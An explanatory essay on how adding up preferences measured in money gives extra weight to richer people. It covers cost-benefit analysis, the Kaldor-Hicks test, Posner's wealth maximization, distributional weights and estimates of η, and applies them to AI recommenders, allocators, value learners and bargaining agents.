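# Wealth weighting when AI systems measure preferences in money

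## How willingness to pay brings wealth into a total

Wealth weighting is the extra weight that a richer person's preferences receive when someone adds up preferences in money. It arises because people with more money can offer more for the same benefit. Economists have long argued about it in cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to compare a policy's gains with its costs in money. In the United States, agencies including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation use this method when they write rules, as Bar-Gill recounts in *Willingness to Pay* (2021). The same problem arises for AI systems that serve many people at once and judge what those people want by bids, prices or spending.

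Suppose Ana earns £100,000 a year and Ben earns £20,000. A system can either give Ana a benefit she would pay up to £500 for or give Ben a benefit he would pay up to £200 for, but not both. Neither of them actually pays, because the system uses these figures only to decide who gets the benefit. If it goes by the larger figure, it chooses Ana. But £500 is 0.5% of Ana's income, while £200 is 1% of Ben's, and it is far from obvious that Ana would gain more.

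### What the two figures measure

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get a benefit or avoid a harm, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give up a benefit or put up with a harm. *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* (Fleurbaey and Hammitt, 2024) builds both from the sum of money that would leave a person exactly as well off with a change as without it. That sum is what the person would pay for an improvement or the compensation they would demand for a harm.

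Willingness to pay and willingness to accept can differ when the stakes are high. People can't pay more than they have, but their wealth doesn't limit how much compensation they would require. Fleurbaey and Hammitt think it plausible that no amount of money would make up for a large increase in someone's risk of dying. Bar-Gill expects willingness to accept to depend less on wealth than willingness to pay does in this kind of policy analysis. In the standard model, the choice of measure matters little for small benefits, because both measures depend on the same marginal utility of income.

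The marginal utility of income is how much an extra unit of money adds to a person's wellbeing. Economists usually assume it falls as income rises. An extra £100 might pay for groceries in one household but go into savings, barely noticed, in another. In the *Income* chapter of their textbook on wellbeing, Layard and De Neve report that life satisfaction in a range of surveys rises roughly in line with the logarithm of income. If that pattern holds, an extra pound adds ten times as much to the life satisfaction of someone with a tenth of the income.

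Bar-Gill's reason for using money is that nobody can observe utility directly. Utility here is a number for how well things go for a person, judged by that person's own preferences. Willingness to pay is a stand-in for utility, and it becomes less accurate the more that wealth distorts it.

### From utility to pounds

To put a size on the effect, economists need a formula for how utility depends on income. The standard one has a single adjustable number, the elasticity, written η (some sources write μ). It is the percentage by which the marginal utility of income falls when income rises by one percent. If y is income, the marginal utility of income is y^(−η). HM Treasury's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) gives the same expression for consumption and describes it as the usual assumption. The utility function behind it is

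u(y) = y^(1−η) ÷ (1 − η), or u(y) = ln y when η = 1.

When η = 0, an extra pound is worth the same to everyone. The higher η is, the faster the value of an extra pound falls as income grows. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, guidance for British officials on appraising public spending, uses a value of 1.0 and also lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5.

Now take a person with income y who could have a benefit that adds Δu to their utility. Paying m for it costs them the utility they would have got from spending m on other things. The most they would pay is the m at which the cost and the gain are equal, which is how Bar-Gill defines willingness to pay:

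u(y) − u(y − m) = Δu.

If m is small compared with income, every pound of it costs about the same amount of utility, namely the marginal utility of income, u′(y). The left-hand side is then close to m × u′(y), and dividing both sides by u′(y) gives

m ≈ Δu ÷ u′(y).

So a small benefit's willingness to pay is the utility gain divided by the marginal utility of income. Since u′(y) is y^(−η), dividing by it is the same as multiplying by y^η:

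m ≈ y^η × Δu.

Adding up what everyone would pay therefore adds up their utility gains, each multiplied by that person's income to the power η, which is wealth weighting. Economists call such a total "unweighted", but Fleurbaey and Hammitt warn that the word can mislead, because giving each person's pounds equal weight is also a choice of weights.

When η = 1, Ana's and Ben's utility gains are approximately their payments as a share of income. Ana's gain is 500 ÷ 100,000, or 0.005, and Ben's is 200 ÷ 20,000, or 0.01. (The exact logarithms give 0.00501 and 0.01005.) Ben gains twice as much utility as Ana, but she offers two and a half times as much money. If the benefit had been worth 0.005 to each of them, Ana would have offered £500 and Ben £100.

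The result depends heavily on η:

| η | Weight on Ana's utility compared with Ben's | Ben's utility gain as a multiple of Ana's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 9.5 | 3.8 |

The middle column shows how many times as much Ana counts when both people would gain equally. The right-hand column applies to the actual offers of £500 and £200. The two gains are equal at an η of about 0.57, and below that Ana gains more, so a poorer person's lower offer doesn't prove a larger benefit. The calculation also assumes that one utility function fits both people and that their gains can be measured on one scale. Judging whether one person's gain in wellbeing is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's is an interpersonal comparison. In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) holds that on most definitions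 of wellbeing there is no objective method for making such comparisons.

Anyone who accepts the comparison can undo the weighting with a distributional weight, which multiplies a person's gains and losses in money before they go into the total and is higher for people with less. A weight of y^(−η) cancels the y^η and leaves the plain sum of utility gains. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* (2023), call weights with this purpose "utility-weights". The plain sum is the simplest social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by the wellbeing of everyone affected. Other such formulas give extra priority to people who are badly off. The unweighted total in money is closer to the Kaldor-Hicks test, the rule that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. In the example, Ana could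 pay Ben £200 to stand aside and keep £300 of her gain, but she pays him nothing.

### Large benefits, and who pays for them

The approximation becomes less accurate as benefits grow, and in Bar-Gill's calculations the distortion also increases. He used a logarithmic utility function to compare a person at the 60th percentile of American wealth, with about $170,000, and one at the 40th, with about $50,000. For small benefits, the richer person's project could rank higher by willingness to pay even when the poorer person's would have produced 3.44 times as much utility. This multiple is almost exactly their wealth ratio of 3.4, as the formula implies for η = 1. For the largest benefits he considered, the multiple was 16.67, because the poorer person cannot offer more than they own. Between the 70th and 30th percentiles, where wealth differs by a factor of 14.7, the multiple ranged from about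 14 to 200. These multiples are upper limits on the error, and they are based on net worth, which is distributed much more unequally than income.

Government valuations can also give more weight to wealthier people. According to Bar-Gill, the US Department of Transportation values an hour saved more highly for people who travel by air or high-speed rail than for people who take the bus between cities, and justifies the difference by their incomes. If two projects cost the same and save the same number of hours, one for air passengers therefore ranks above one for bus passengers. When valuing lives, however, American regulators usually use the same figure per life saved for rich and poor.

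It matters a great deal whether the people who benefit also bear the cost. Suppose the benefit costs £300 and whoever receives it has to pay. Ana would be £200 better off by her own estimate. Ben would be £100 worse off, since £300 would buy him rent or food that he values more, and even a well-meaning planner would harm him by forcing him to buy it. Bar-Gill concludes that individual willingness to pay is a good guide in such cases, which include safety features whose cost car makers pass on to buyers. It is a poor guide for benefits that come out of a common fund, such as better schools paid for from general taxation. Ben offers little for these because he has other uses for the money, but he isn't being asked to spend it.

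### Wealth, need and taste in a single offer

Ana's £500 could come from a strong wish for the benefit or from having plenty of money, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation*, a 2024 economics paper, models each buyer as having a taste for the good, t, and an income, y. Someone who buys at price p has utility t + u(y − p), and someone who does not buy has utility u(y). Willingness to pay is the price at which the two are equal, and it rises with both taste and income. The planner in the model observes willingness to pay but not taste or income. With η = 1, an offer of £200 from Ben points to a utility gain of 0.01, and the same offer from Ana points to a gain of 0.002.

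Need is harder to place. Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective ...?* (1977), wrote the amount of a scarce good that a person demands as

x = A − Bλp + ε,

where p is the price, λ is the marginal utility of an extra dollar, ε is how much the person wants the good, and A and B are constants. A poorer person has a higher λ, so the same price puts them off more even when they want the good just as much. Weitzman deliberately called ε "need", and avoided "taste" and "preference", because he had in mind goods like medical care, basic food and legal aid, whose just distribution a society may regard as an end in itself. The algebra would be the same with either word. Ben might offer £200 for a hearing aid or for a concert ticket, and to say that the hearing aid has the stronger claim is a moral judgment that the £200 cannot supply.

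Need can also affect people's offers through λ. Weitzman assumed, to simplify his exposition, that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone with the same income. But someone with heavy care costs has less left for everything else than a colleague on the same salary, so each remaining dollar matters more to them and they offer less for other things. A correction based only on income would miss this difference.

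Wealth probably explains more of the variation in offers for some goods than for others. Dworczak, in *Inequality and Market Design* (2024), suggests that the link between high offers and low social priority is strongest for expensive things that meet basic needs, such as housing and health care. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) assumes that richer people value quality in housing and education more, but that the people who most value childcare and disability care tend to be poorer or otherwise disadvantaged. Both are modelling assumptions about how markets work, and neither argument includes measurements to support them.

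Anyone who infers utility from an offer without outside information has to make an assumption. An unweighted total fits the assumption that a pound is worth the same to everybody. On that assumption, Ana's £500 offer and Ben's £200 offer show that she wants her benefit two and a half times as much as he wants his. One could equally assume that the benefit does the same good to both, so the gap shows only that a pound is worth two and a half times as much to Ben. Hammitt describes this inference as one established way to estimate the marginal utility of income. In *The Assumption of Equal Marginal Utility of Income*, Medin, Nyborg and Bateman tried both assumptions on seven surveys that had asked people what they would pay for environmental goods. Switching from the first assumption to the second greatly changed the total benefits, even though the survey answers stayed the same.

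### Where money enters an AI system

The arithmetic is the same whether an official or a machine does it. An AI system takes on wealth weighting when money is used to measure what people want, either in the objective its developers set or in the data it learns from.

A recommender is an AI system that chooses what to show or advise each person, such as videos, products or advertisements. Money can enter its choices through sellers' bids for a place on the screen and through predicted revenue, the system's estimate of what each possible recommendation will earn. A seller's bid depends on what the seller expects the viewer to spend, so the viewer's wealth counts indirectly. Ana and Ben can be in competition even though they each get their own list, because a single model usually produces both lists. If its developers train it to raise total revenue, the training will favour a change that brings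 in £500 from people like Ana over one that brings in £200 from people like Ben.

An allocator is an AI system that decides who gets a scarce good or service, such as a clinic appointment or time on a shared computer. With an allocator, Ana and Ben compete directly. In Dworczak's model, the designer of an allocator that works by bids learns what people are willing to pay but cannot observe the wealth, health and circumstances that bear on who ought to come first. Wealth can also enter less visibly, through past spending. A company may give priority to the customers who have spent most, or treat earlier spending as a sign of need, and in both cases people who could not afford much before fall behind again. Some designers keep the bidding but remove the effect of wealth by giving everyone an equal budget of a special currency to bid with.

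A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or words and acts on the result. Developers who want to combine many people's preferences need a common scale, and *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), a study of formulas for combining people's views, mentions that in economics one might simply use a price as the utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cautions that a sum of the preferences people express need not track their total welfare. The two can differ when preferences are inferred from purchases. Suppose the benefits from the example are on sale at £300 each, with η = 1. Ana buys hers, because paying £300 lowers her utility by 0.003 and the benefit raises it by 0.005. Ben does not buy his, because paying £300 would lower his utility by 0.015 and the benefit would raise it by only 0.01. A value learner with data on these two choices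 but not on incomes will infer that Ana wants her benefit more, even though Ben would gain twice as much from his.

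## The case for adding up money without weights

Someone can accept that an extra pound matters more to Ben than to Ana and still want an official, or an AI system, to add up their pounds without weights. Harberger (2008), in *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, expects nearly everyone to agree that an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, but he still counts every dollar equally. The theory behind this dates from 1939, when two economists looked for a way to recommend policies without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

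### A test without comparisons

In the 1930s, economists in Britain were arguing about whether they could recommend any policy. A favourite example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the British duties on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. Roy Harrod said that it counted as a gain for the whole community only if individuals were treated as in some sense equal. Without that assumption, he thought, economists would have no advice to give. Lionel Robbins replied that the assumption was arbitrary and that economists should admit they were making it.

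Kaldor (1939), in *Welfare Propositions of Economics and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that economists can recommend repealing the Corn Laws without judging whose satisfaction matters more. Repeal lowers the price of corn and moves income from landlords to other people. The government could tax those whose incomes rose and give the money to the landlords, leaving everyone with the same income as before and cheaper bread. For Kaldor, the possibility of such a scheme was enough to justify the recommendation. He considered whether the government should actually compensate the landlords a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

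The compensation has to cover more than lost income. Kaldor mentioned workers who enjoy their trade and have to leave it. They would need more than their old wage to be as well off as before, so a rise in national income does not prove that a change passes the test.

Hicks took up the idea in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939). He compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An investigator could ignore them and use his own, but Hicks thought that was a job for prophets and social reformers. Combining the readings would require weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any set, including equal weights. He wanted to avoid weights altogether, and Kaldor's test let him do so.

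Giving Ana the benefit passes this test because she could compensate Ben and still come out ahead. Giving it to Ben fails because he would pay at most £200 and Ana would want about £500. In 1940 Hicks approached the question from the losers' side. *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* (Glick and Lozada, 2021) describes the version that now carries his name, in which a change fails if the losers could pay the winners enough to give it up. Choosing Ana passes here too, because Ben's £200 would not persuade her to give up something worth £500 to her. Neither test requires knowing which of them would gain more wellbeing, but this also limits what the result can mean. *Kaldor on Welfare* (Graaff, 1989) concludes that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency.

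### Why count every pound the same

Harberger sums up the usual method in three rules. Analysts measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, measure a cost by what suppliers would need to be paid, and add up the results regardless of who gains or loses. He defends the third rule partly by pointing to what analysts know how to measure. They can report that a farm policy wastes $800 million and leave elected officials to decide whether its other effects are worth that much.

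He would let analysts put a price on something hard to value, such as a life saved, if they can estimate it reasonably well. He accepts a range of 10% to 30% but considers a range of 300% or more useless. Distributional weights do badly by this standard because they vary so much with η and economists don't agree on how to choose it.

Harberger also worries about the decisions that weights would lead to. Suppose a project gives poorer people benefits worth 500 and costs richer people 1,000. Without weights, it loses 500. With a weight of 1.5 on the benefits and 0.5 on the costs, the benefits become 750 and the costs 500, so the project passes. But the government could have given the poorer people money instead. Harberger assumes that collecting and delivering the money would use up a third of it. Taking 1,000 from the richer group would then get about 667 to the poorer group, which is more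 than the 500 the project delivers.

If the winners' weight is k times the losers' weight, a project can cost up to k times what it delivers and still pass. Ben's pounds have five times the weight of Ana's when η = 1, so a system using those weights would take £499 from Ana to deliver £100 to Ben. Weights between 0.9 and 1.1 would avoid such results, but Harberger notes that they would do little for the poor and would not satisfy people who like weights. This is one reason many defenders of unweighted totals would leave redistribution to taxes and benefits.

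*On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1980) replied to an earlier version of Harberger's argument and accused him of using a Morton's fork, an argument that opponents lose either way. Harberger had complained that large weights would justify very wasteful projects, and that in tax design the same approach could produce marginal rates that fall as income rises, which the public considers unfair. So weights would redistribute too much through projects and too little through taxes. Both complaints could be true, but anyone who objects to the wasteful projects still has to say how much waste is acceptable to help poorer people, and an answer implies a weight.

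The economist Robin Hanson gives a different defence on his blog *Overcoming Bias*. People who disagree about right and wrong can still agree on a deal, and he sees the policy adviser's job as finding deals for them. Suppose Ana values the benefit at £500 and Ben values it at £200, but a system gives it to Ben because his pounds have a higher weight. Both would be £150 better off if Ana had the benefit instead and paid Ben £350 for it. A planner who cares mainly about Ben should prefer this deal too. The unweighted total is higher when Ana gets the benefit, as she does in the deal, while the weighted total is higher when Ben gets it.

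This seems to me the best argument for unweighted totals, but it depends entirely on Ana paying the £350. If she gets the benefit without paying, Ben would have been better off with the weights.

### When a change and its reversal both pass

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found a contradiction in Kaldor's test. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, explains it with two people, Adam and Eve, and two goods. Suppose that Adam thinks a loaf of bread is worth two bottles of wine, while Eve thinks a bottle is worth two loaves. They can have either of these plans:

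| | Adam gets | Eve gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bread plan | 4 loaves | 6 loaves and 4 bottles |
| Wine plan | 4 loaves and 6 bottles | 4 bottles |

If the bread plan is replaced by the wine plan, Eve loses six loaves and would accept three bottles in return. Adam gains six bottles, so he could give her three and keep three, and the switch passes. In a switch back, Adam loses six bottles and would accept three loaves for them. Eve gains six loaves, so she could give him three and keep three. This switch also passes, so each plan is an improvement on the other.

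Scitovsky's remedy was to require that a change pass the test and its reversal fail it. Under that rule, neither plan beats the other. But suppose they switch to the wine plan and Adam actually gives Eve three bottles. Eve now has seven bottles, which she likes exactly as much as her original six loaves and four bottles, and Adam is three bottles better off. Going back would give Eve no gain from which to compensate Adam, so the reversal fails and, in this example, the contradiction disappears.

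Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that Scitovsky's rule could produce different results for the same stock of goods, depending on who held them. He would call one plan better only if it ranked higher under every possible distribution of the goods, a much harder standard to meet.

Totals in money have a similar problem. Feldman reports an example by Robin Boadway in which a change alters the prices of goods but not their quantities, and the total of gains and losses in money is positive both for the change and for its reversal. Later work found that this is normal when relative prices change and people respond by buying different things. The totals are consistent if relative prices don't change, or if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every income. Feldman advises practical economists to hope that prices don't change much, which is reasonable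 for an allocator that hands out one clinic appointment but less so for a system that sets rents across a city.

### Paying to get something, or being paid to give it up

Willingness to pay and willingness to accept can also point to different people. With η = 1, someone with income y who would pay m to get a benefit would need

a = m × y ÷ (y − m)

to give it up. Ben would pay £200 for the benefit in the original example and would accept about £202 to part with it. But as m approaches his whole income, a grows without limit.

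Suppose that Ana and Ben both want the same flat for a year, and that Ben would give up half his income for it:

| | Would pay to get the flat | Would accept to give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | £15,000 | £17,647 |
| Ben | £10,000 | £20,000 |

Ana ranks first by willingness to pay, and Ben ranks first by willingness to accept. Ana's £15,000 is not enough to buy the flat from Ben if he has it, and Ben's £10,000 is not enough to buy it from Ana if she does. On Kaldor's test, whoever starts with the flat should therefore keep it. Moving the flat passes the Hicks test in either direction, because the person losing it could not pay the other enough to call off the move. Neither test takes into account that, by the utility formula, Ben gains more than four times as much from the flat as Ana does.

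A designer therefore can't settle a case like this by adding up money until somebody has decided who starts with the right to the flat. That decision can determine who ends up with housing, medical treatment or a job, though it hardly affects who ends up with cheap things.

### When nobody pays

Kaldor was content to leave compensation to politicians. Hicks was less comfortable, and wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" because reformers had usually not compensated the losers. He did not think they always should. But he advised economists to do more than check whether a total is positive, by considering each reform together with a way of paying for the losses and counting any harm the payments did to production. He expected many reforms with small gains to fail this test.

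In 1941 Hicks suggested that if a society adopted every change that passed the test and no others, almost everyone would probably be better off in the long run, even without compensation, because people who lost from one change would gain from others.

This works if the gains fall on different people at different times, but it works badly if income helps decide who wins. Suppose Ana and Ben compete for a series of small benefits. Each time, the utility each would get is a random number, equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the same maximum. With η = 1, Ana offers five times as much as Ben for the same gain, so Ben wins only when he would gain more than five times as much as she would, which happens in one round out of ten. Over many rounds, he gets just over a quarter of the utility he would get if they tossed a coin each time.

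The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner brought this way of thinking into law in the 1970s. Every lawsuit has a loser, as Glick and Lozada point out, so judges cannot limit themselves to changes that harm nobody. Posner argued that they should aim for wealth maximization, which means giving rights and goods to the people who value them most in money. He acknowledged the consequences in his textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*, using the example of a scarce growth hormone that one poor child needs to avoid dwarfism and that would make one rich child a few inches taller. The hormone would bring more happiness to the poor family, but by Posner's definition it is more valuable to the rich one, which can pay for it.

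The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980) whether an increase in wealth, in this sense, is good in any way. In his example, Derek would sell a book for $2 and Amartya would pay $3 for it. An official takes the book from Derek, gives it to Amartya, and pays Derek nothing. Wealth has risen by a dollar. Dworkin then adds that Derek is poor and sick, that the book is one of his few comforts, and that he would sell it only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and will probably never read it. Dworkin saw no way in which the transfer had improved things. If he is right, an increase in wealth has no value of its own to trade off against fairness.

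Posner replied that he valued wealth mainly for what it leads to. People in a wealth-maximizing society have to produce things that others will pay for, and he expected such a society to do well on happiness and rights too. He also argued that someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the risk, and that people could consent to efficient legal rules in the same way because those rules lower their costs over a lifetime. Dworkin answered that people who would have agreed to a rule have not actually agreed to it.

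Consent is a better argument for some rules than for others. A driver might accept an efficient rule about road accidents without knowing whether they will end up suing or being sued. But Ben already knows that he earns less than Ana, so unless he gets something in return, he has no reason to accept a rule under which he loses nine rounds in ten. Posner's argument about consequences is harder to dismiss, but it is a claim about whole societies, so it needs evidence about them and does not show that Amartya should have Derek's book.

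Glick and Lozada go further and argue that every standard definition of an efficiency improvement favours people who are already wealthy, in part because these definitions depend on who owns what to begin with. *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights* (2016) is milder. It credits the Kaldor-Hicks test with avoiding comparisons between people, but notes that economists have known of the test's flaws since Scitovsky.

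Kaldor's test shows that Ana could pay Ben enough from her gain to leave both of them better off. If she doesn't pay him, she gains and he misses out. Anyone who calls this better than the reverse has to judge that her gain matters more than his would have, which is the kind of judgment Kaldor set out to avoid.

### Agents that would actually pay

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines a world in which the payments actually happen. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He proposes that everyone have a personal AI agent that makes deals for them based on their preferences.

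The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. He argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a factory and the neighbours bothered by its smoke could reach a deal themselves, without the usual remedy of regulation. The factory would pay to keep polluting if that was worth more to it than clean air was to them, and otherwise it would stop. In practice, the transaction costs of finding everyone affected, agreeing terms and enforcing them are too high. Krier thinks AI agents could cut these costs so much that legal work costing $10,000 today might cost pennies.

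In his main example, a family has a child with asthma, and their agent asks a high price for letting diesel trucks onto their street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital quickly, the agents drop the price to zero or even pay to clear the way. The great advantage over an official who only adds up offers is that the residents get the money, so Derek would either be paid for his book or keep it.

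The residents' incomes still affect the result. Suppose Ana and Ben live on different streets, and a truck's fumes would do each of them the same harm, a loss of 0.0001 in utility. With η = 1, avoiding the fumes is worth £10 to Ana and £2 to Ben. Avoiding either street adds £5 to the truck's costs.

| Who starts with the right | On Ana's street | On Ben's street |
|---|---|---|
| Residents have a right to clean air | The truck avoids the street | The truck drives through and pays Ben between £2 and £5 |
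| The truck has a right to drive through | Ana pays between £5 and £10, and the truck avoids the street | The truck drives through and Ben gets nothing |

Ben gets the fumes and Ana doesn't, whoever has the right. This matches Coase's prediction that when bargaining costs little, the street will be used the same way whoever starts with the right. But who gets paid depends on who has the right. If Ben has it, the deal leaves him no worse off than clean air would have. If the truck has it, he breathes the fumes without being paid, because he can't afford to offer £5.

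Krier acknowledges both problems. He says wealth influences willingness to pay, and that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now. He calls the choice of who starts with a right "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". When the stakes are high, that choice can also change who ends up with what, as it did with the flat. Krier would start from the rights people have under existing law and let democratic politics change them.

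He adds that people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which is called the endowment effect. He considers it an open question whether agents should correct for this. If Ben had the flat and his agent treated the whole gap between £10,000 and £20,000 as a bias, it would sell the flat to Ana for between £10,000 and £15,000. The sale would leave Ben worse off, because the gap in that example comes from his low income.

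Krier suggests several ways to protect people with less money. Governments could provide vouchers for a basic agent, much as they pay for public defenders. The vouchers would be generous for healthcare choices, education and democratic decisions, but would not cover parking disputes. Ben would then have a competent negotiator, but still only £2 to offer for clean air. Krier also mentions giving everyone a basic allocation of computing credits or "agent wealth" to spend as they like. If people could bid with this allocation, it would come closer to an equal budget.

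Agents could also form coalitions. Krier imagines 10,000 residents near a factory naming a single price for putting up with more pollution. That would stop the factory from dealing with them one by one and might win them a larger share of its profits. The lowest price they could accept would still depend on their incomes. If each resident suffered the harm in the truck example, 10,000 people like Ben would need £20,000 and 10,000 people like Ana would need £100,000.

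For community values such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would replace bids with votes that count equally whatever a person's wealth. Yet in his example of a dispute about an ugly new building, he settles it with money. The developer's agent looks for a price that the homeowners will accept, and the building goes ahead if the developer can pay it. Krier doesn't say how to decide which disputes go to a vote and which go to the highest bidder, though for Ben that decision may matter more than the quality of his agent.

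Homeowners in the same dispute might demand absurd prices. Krier would have them enter their minimum prices privately, and the group would then make one offer, so anyone who exaggerates risks losing the deal. He would also charge persistent exaggerators a Harberger tax, which is a regular tax on the price they claim. The tax discourages bluffing, but a rich owner can afford to pay it for longer than a poor one.

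Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, also expect AI agents to make searching, negotiating and contracting much cheaper. They are less sure who will benefit. If agents reveal more about what their users want, firms can set a separate price for each customer. That could make markets more efficient, but it could also let firms exploit customers who are less able to switch to another seller. Agents might hold back information to get a better price, and firms might make their prices harder to compare. Cheap agents can also cause congestion, as when applicants use AI to flood employers with tailored applications.

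Krier expects access to good agents to become fairly equal, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Shahidi and colleagues agree that software is cheap to copy, which should keep prices down, but they add that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power it uses. In that case, the price of a good agent could rise with the value of the deal. They also expect some platforms to supply their own agents, which would be convenient but might steer users towards whatever suits the platform. If Ana pays for a powerful independent agent and Ben uses a free one from the company he is bargaining with, she will have the better negotiator as well as the larger budget.

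## The case for weighting money by income

Even with a skilled bargaining agent, Ben would still have only £2 to offer for clean air. Distributional weights change how much his £2 counts. To use them, an official or an AI system needs each person's offer and income, and a value for η.

### How a social welfare function produces weights

The usual argument for weights starts from the simplest social welfare function, in which society's welfare, W, is the sum of everyone's utility:

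W = u(y₁) + u(y₂) + … + u(yₙ).

A small benefit worth m to someone raises their utility, and so W, by about m × u′(y). Each person's pounds therefore have a weight of u′(y), which is y^(−η) with the standard utility function. Analysts usually divide this by the marginal utility of a person on some reference income, r, to get a more convenient number:

weight = (y ÷ r)^(−η).

Someone on the reference income has a weight of 1, so a weighted total of £1,000 represents as much good as giving £1,000 to people on that income would do.

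With a reference income of £50,000 and η = 1, Ana's weight is 0.5 and Ben's is 2.5. Their offers of £500 and £200 count as £250 and £500, so Ben comes first.

| η | Ana's £500 counts as | Ben's £200 counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £500 | £200 |
| 0.57 | £337 | £337 |
| 1 | £250 | £500 |
| 1.25 | £210 | £629 |
| 1.4 | £189 | £721 |
| 2 | £125 | £1,250 |

The choice of reference income doesn't affect who comes first, because it raises or lowers every weight in the same proportion. It matters when a weighted benefit is compared with an unweighted cost. Suppose Ben's benefit would cost a public fund £400. With η = 1, his £200 counts as £500 if the reference income is £50,000, so the spending looks worthwhile, but as only £300 if the reference income is £30,000, so the spending looks wasteful. Weighting the cost too, using the incomes of the taxpayers who bear it, solves this because the reference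 income then cancels out.

These weights are accurate only for small benefits. In the earlier example of the flat, Ben would have paid half his income and Ana 15% of hers. His gain is 3.3 times hers using weights with η = 1, but 4.3 times hers using the full utility formula, because each further pound Ben gives up lowers his utility more than the one before.

### What η is likely to be

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the British Treasury commissioned, compared four ways of estimating η from British data:

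| Evidence | What researchers look at | Estimate of η |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | How steeply tax rates rise with income | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Saving | How people shift spending between years as interest rates change | 1.6 |
| Insurance | How much of their wealth people insure | 2.2 |
| Life satisfaction | How reported satisfaction rises with income | 1.3 |

The tax method assumes that governments set income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. On that assumption,

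η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) ÷ ln(1 − average tax rate).

If someone pays 20% of their income in tax and 30% on their next pound, η is about 1.6. If the two rates are equal, η is 1. Freeman and Groom like this evidence because tax rates are a collective decision about who should bear a burden. But governments also set taxes to raise revenue, keep people working, prevent avoidance and please voters, so the rates reflect more than views about sacrifice.

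The saving and insurance estimates come from private decisions. People may buy insurance because they misjudge a risk or dislike uncertainty, and neither motive is evidence of how much an extra pound is worth to a rich person compared with a poor one. The life satisfaction estimate addresses this comparison more directly, but it relies on people in different circumstances using the survey scale in the same way. Its margin of error includes 1, the value that fits the logarithmic pattern described earlier.

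In a 2019 paper, Groom and David Maddison had already pooled the British estimates to get 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.44 to 1.61. Freeman and Groom nevertheless recommend 1.25, partly because the pooled figure depends on those private decisions and partly because experts tend to favour lower values. In one published survey of experts, the average recommendation was 1.35 and the median was 1. A survey of philosophers had a median of 1.25. In *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, Acland (2025) prefers 1.6, the middle of a range of 1.2 to 2.0 from a recent review of estimates.

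Harberger's worry about waste gives another way to judge a value of η. If a government transfers money from one person to someone with half the income, η = 1 allows up to 50% of the money to be lost in the transfer. The limit is 58% for η = 1.25 and 75% for η = 2. Anyone who finds 75% absurd has a moral reason, though not an empirical one, to choose a lower value.

For Ana and Ben, the disagreement over η doesn't matter, because all the British estimates are well above 0.57. But if Ana had offered £2,000, the ranking would change at an η of 1.43. Ana would get the benefit under Freeman and Groom's estimate of 1.25, but Ben would get it under Acland's 1.6. A designer who uses weights should therefore report the value of η at which the decision changes. Officials who follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's manual for appraising public spending, already calculate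 such thresholds, called switching values, for their main assumptions.

### Correcting for income or giving priority to the poor

The weights described so far only undo the effect of income. Some people also want to give priority to the badly off, because they think a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to them. According to Acland and Greenberg, the legal scholar Matthew Adler calls this idea the "diminishing moral value of welfare".

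A social welfare function can include both. Instead of adding up utilities, it first puts each one through a function g that rises more slowly as utility increases:

W = g(u(y₁)) + g(u(y₂)) + … + g(u(yₙ)).

The weight on a person's pounds is then proportional to g′(u) × u′(y), where u′(y) corrects for income and g′(u) gives priority to people with less wellbeing.

Acland and Greenberg want analysts to correct for income but not to give poorer people extra priority. They argue that a total without the correction is a biased measure of welfare. In their example, a policy gives a corporate lawyer a benefit worth $100 and costs a cleaner $90. An unweighted analysis shows a net gain of $10, and they expect many people to find it repugnant to call that a benefit to society. They think giving the cleaner extra priority is a moral judgment that belongs to elected decision makers. Those decision makers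 should see the effects on total welfare and on inequality as separate figures.

A single weight can hide which judgments produced it. Suppose an analyst uses η = 1, which gives Ben's pounds five times the weight of Ana's, and then doubles Ben's weight because he is worse off, so his pounds count ten times as much as hers. Another analyst who gives no one priority but believes η is 1.43 gets the same ratio. A minister who saw only the weighted total could not tell whether the analysts disagreed about how money affects wellbeing or about justice.

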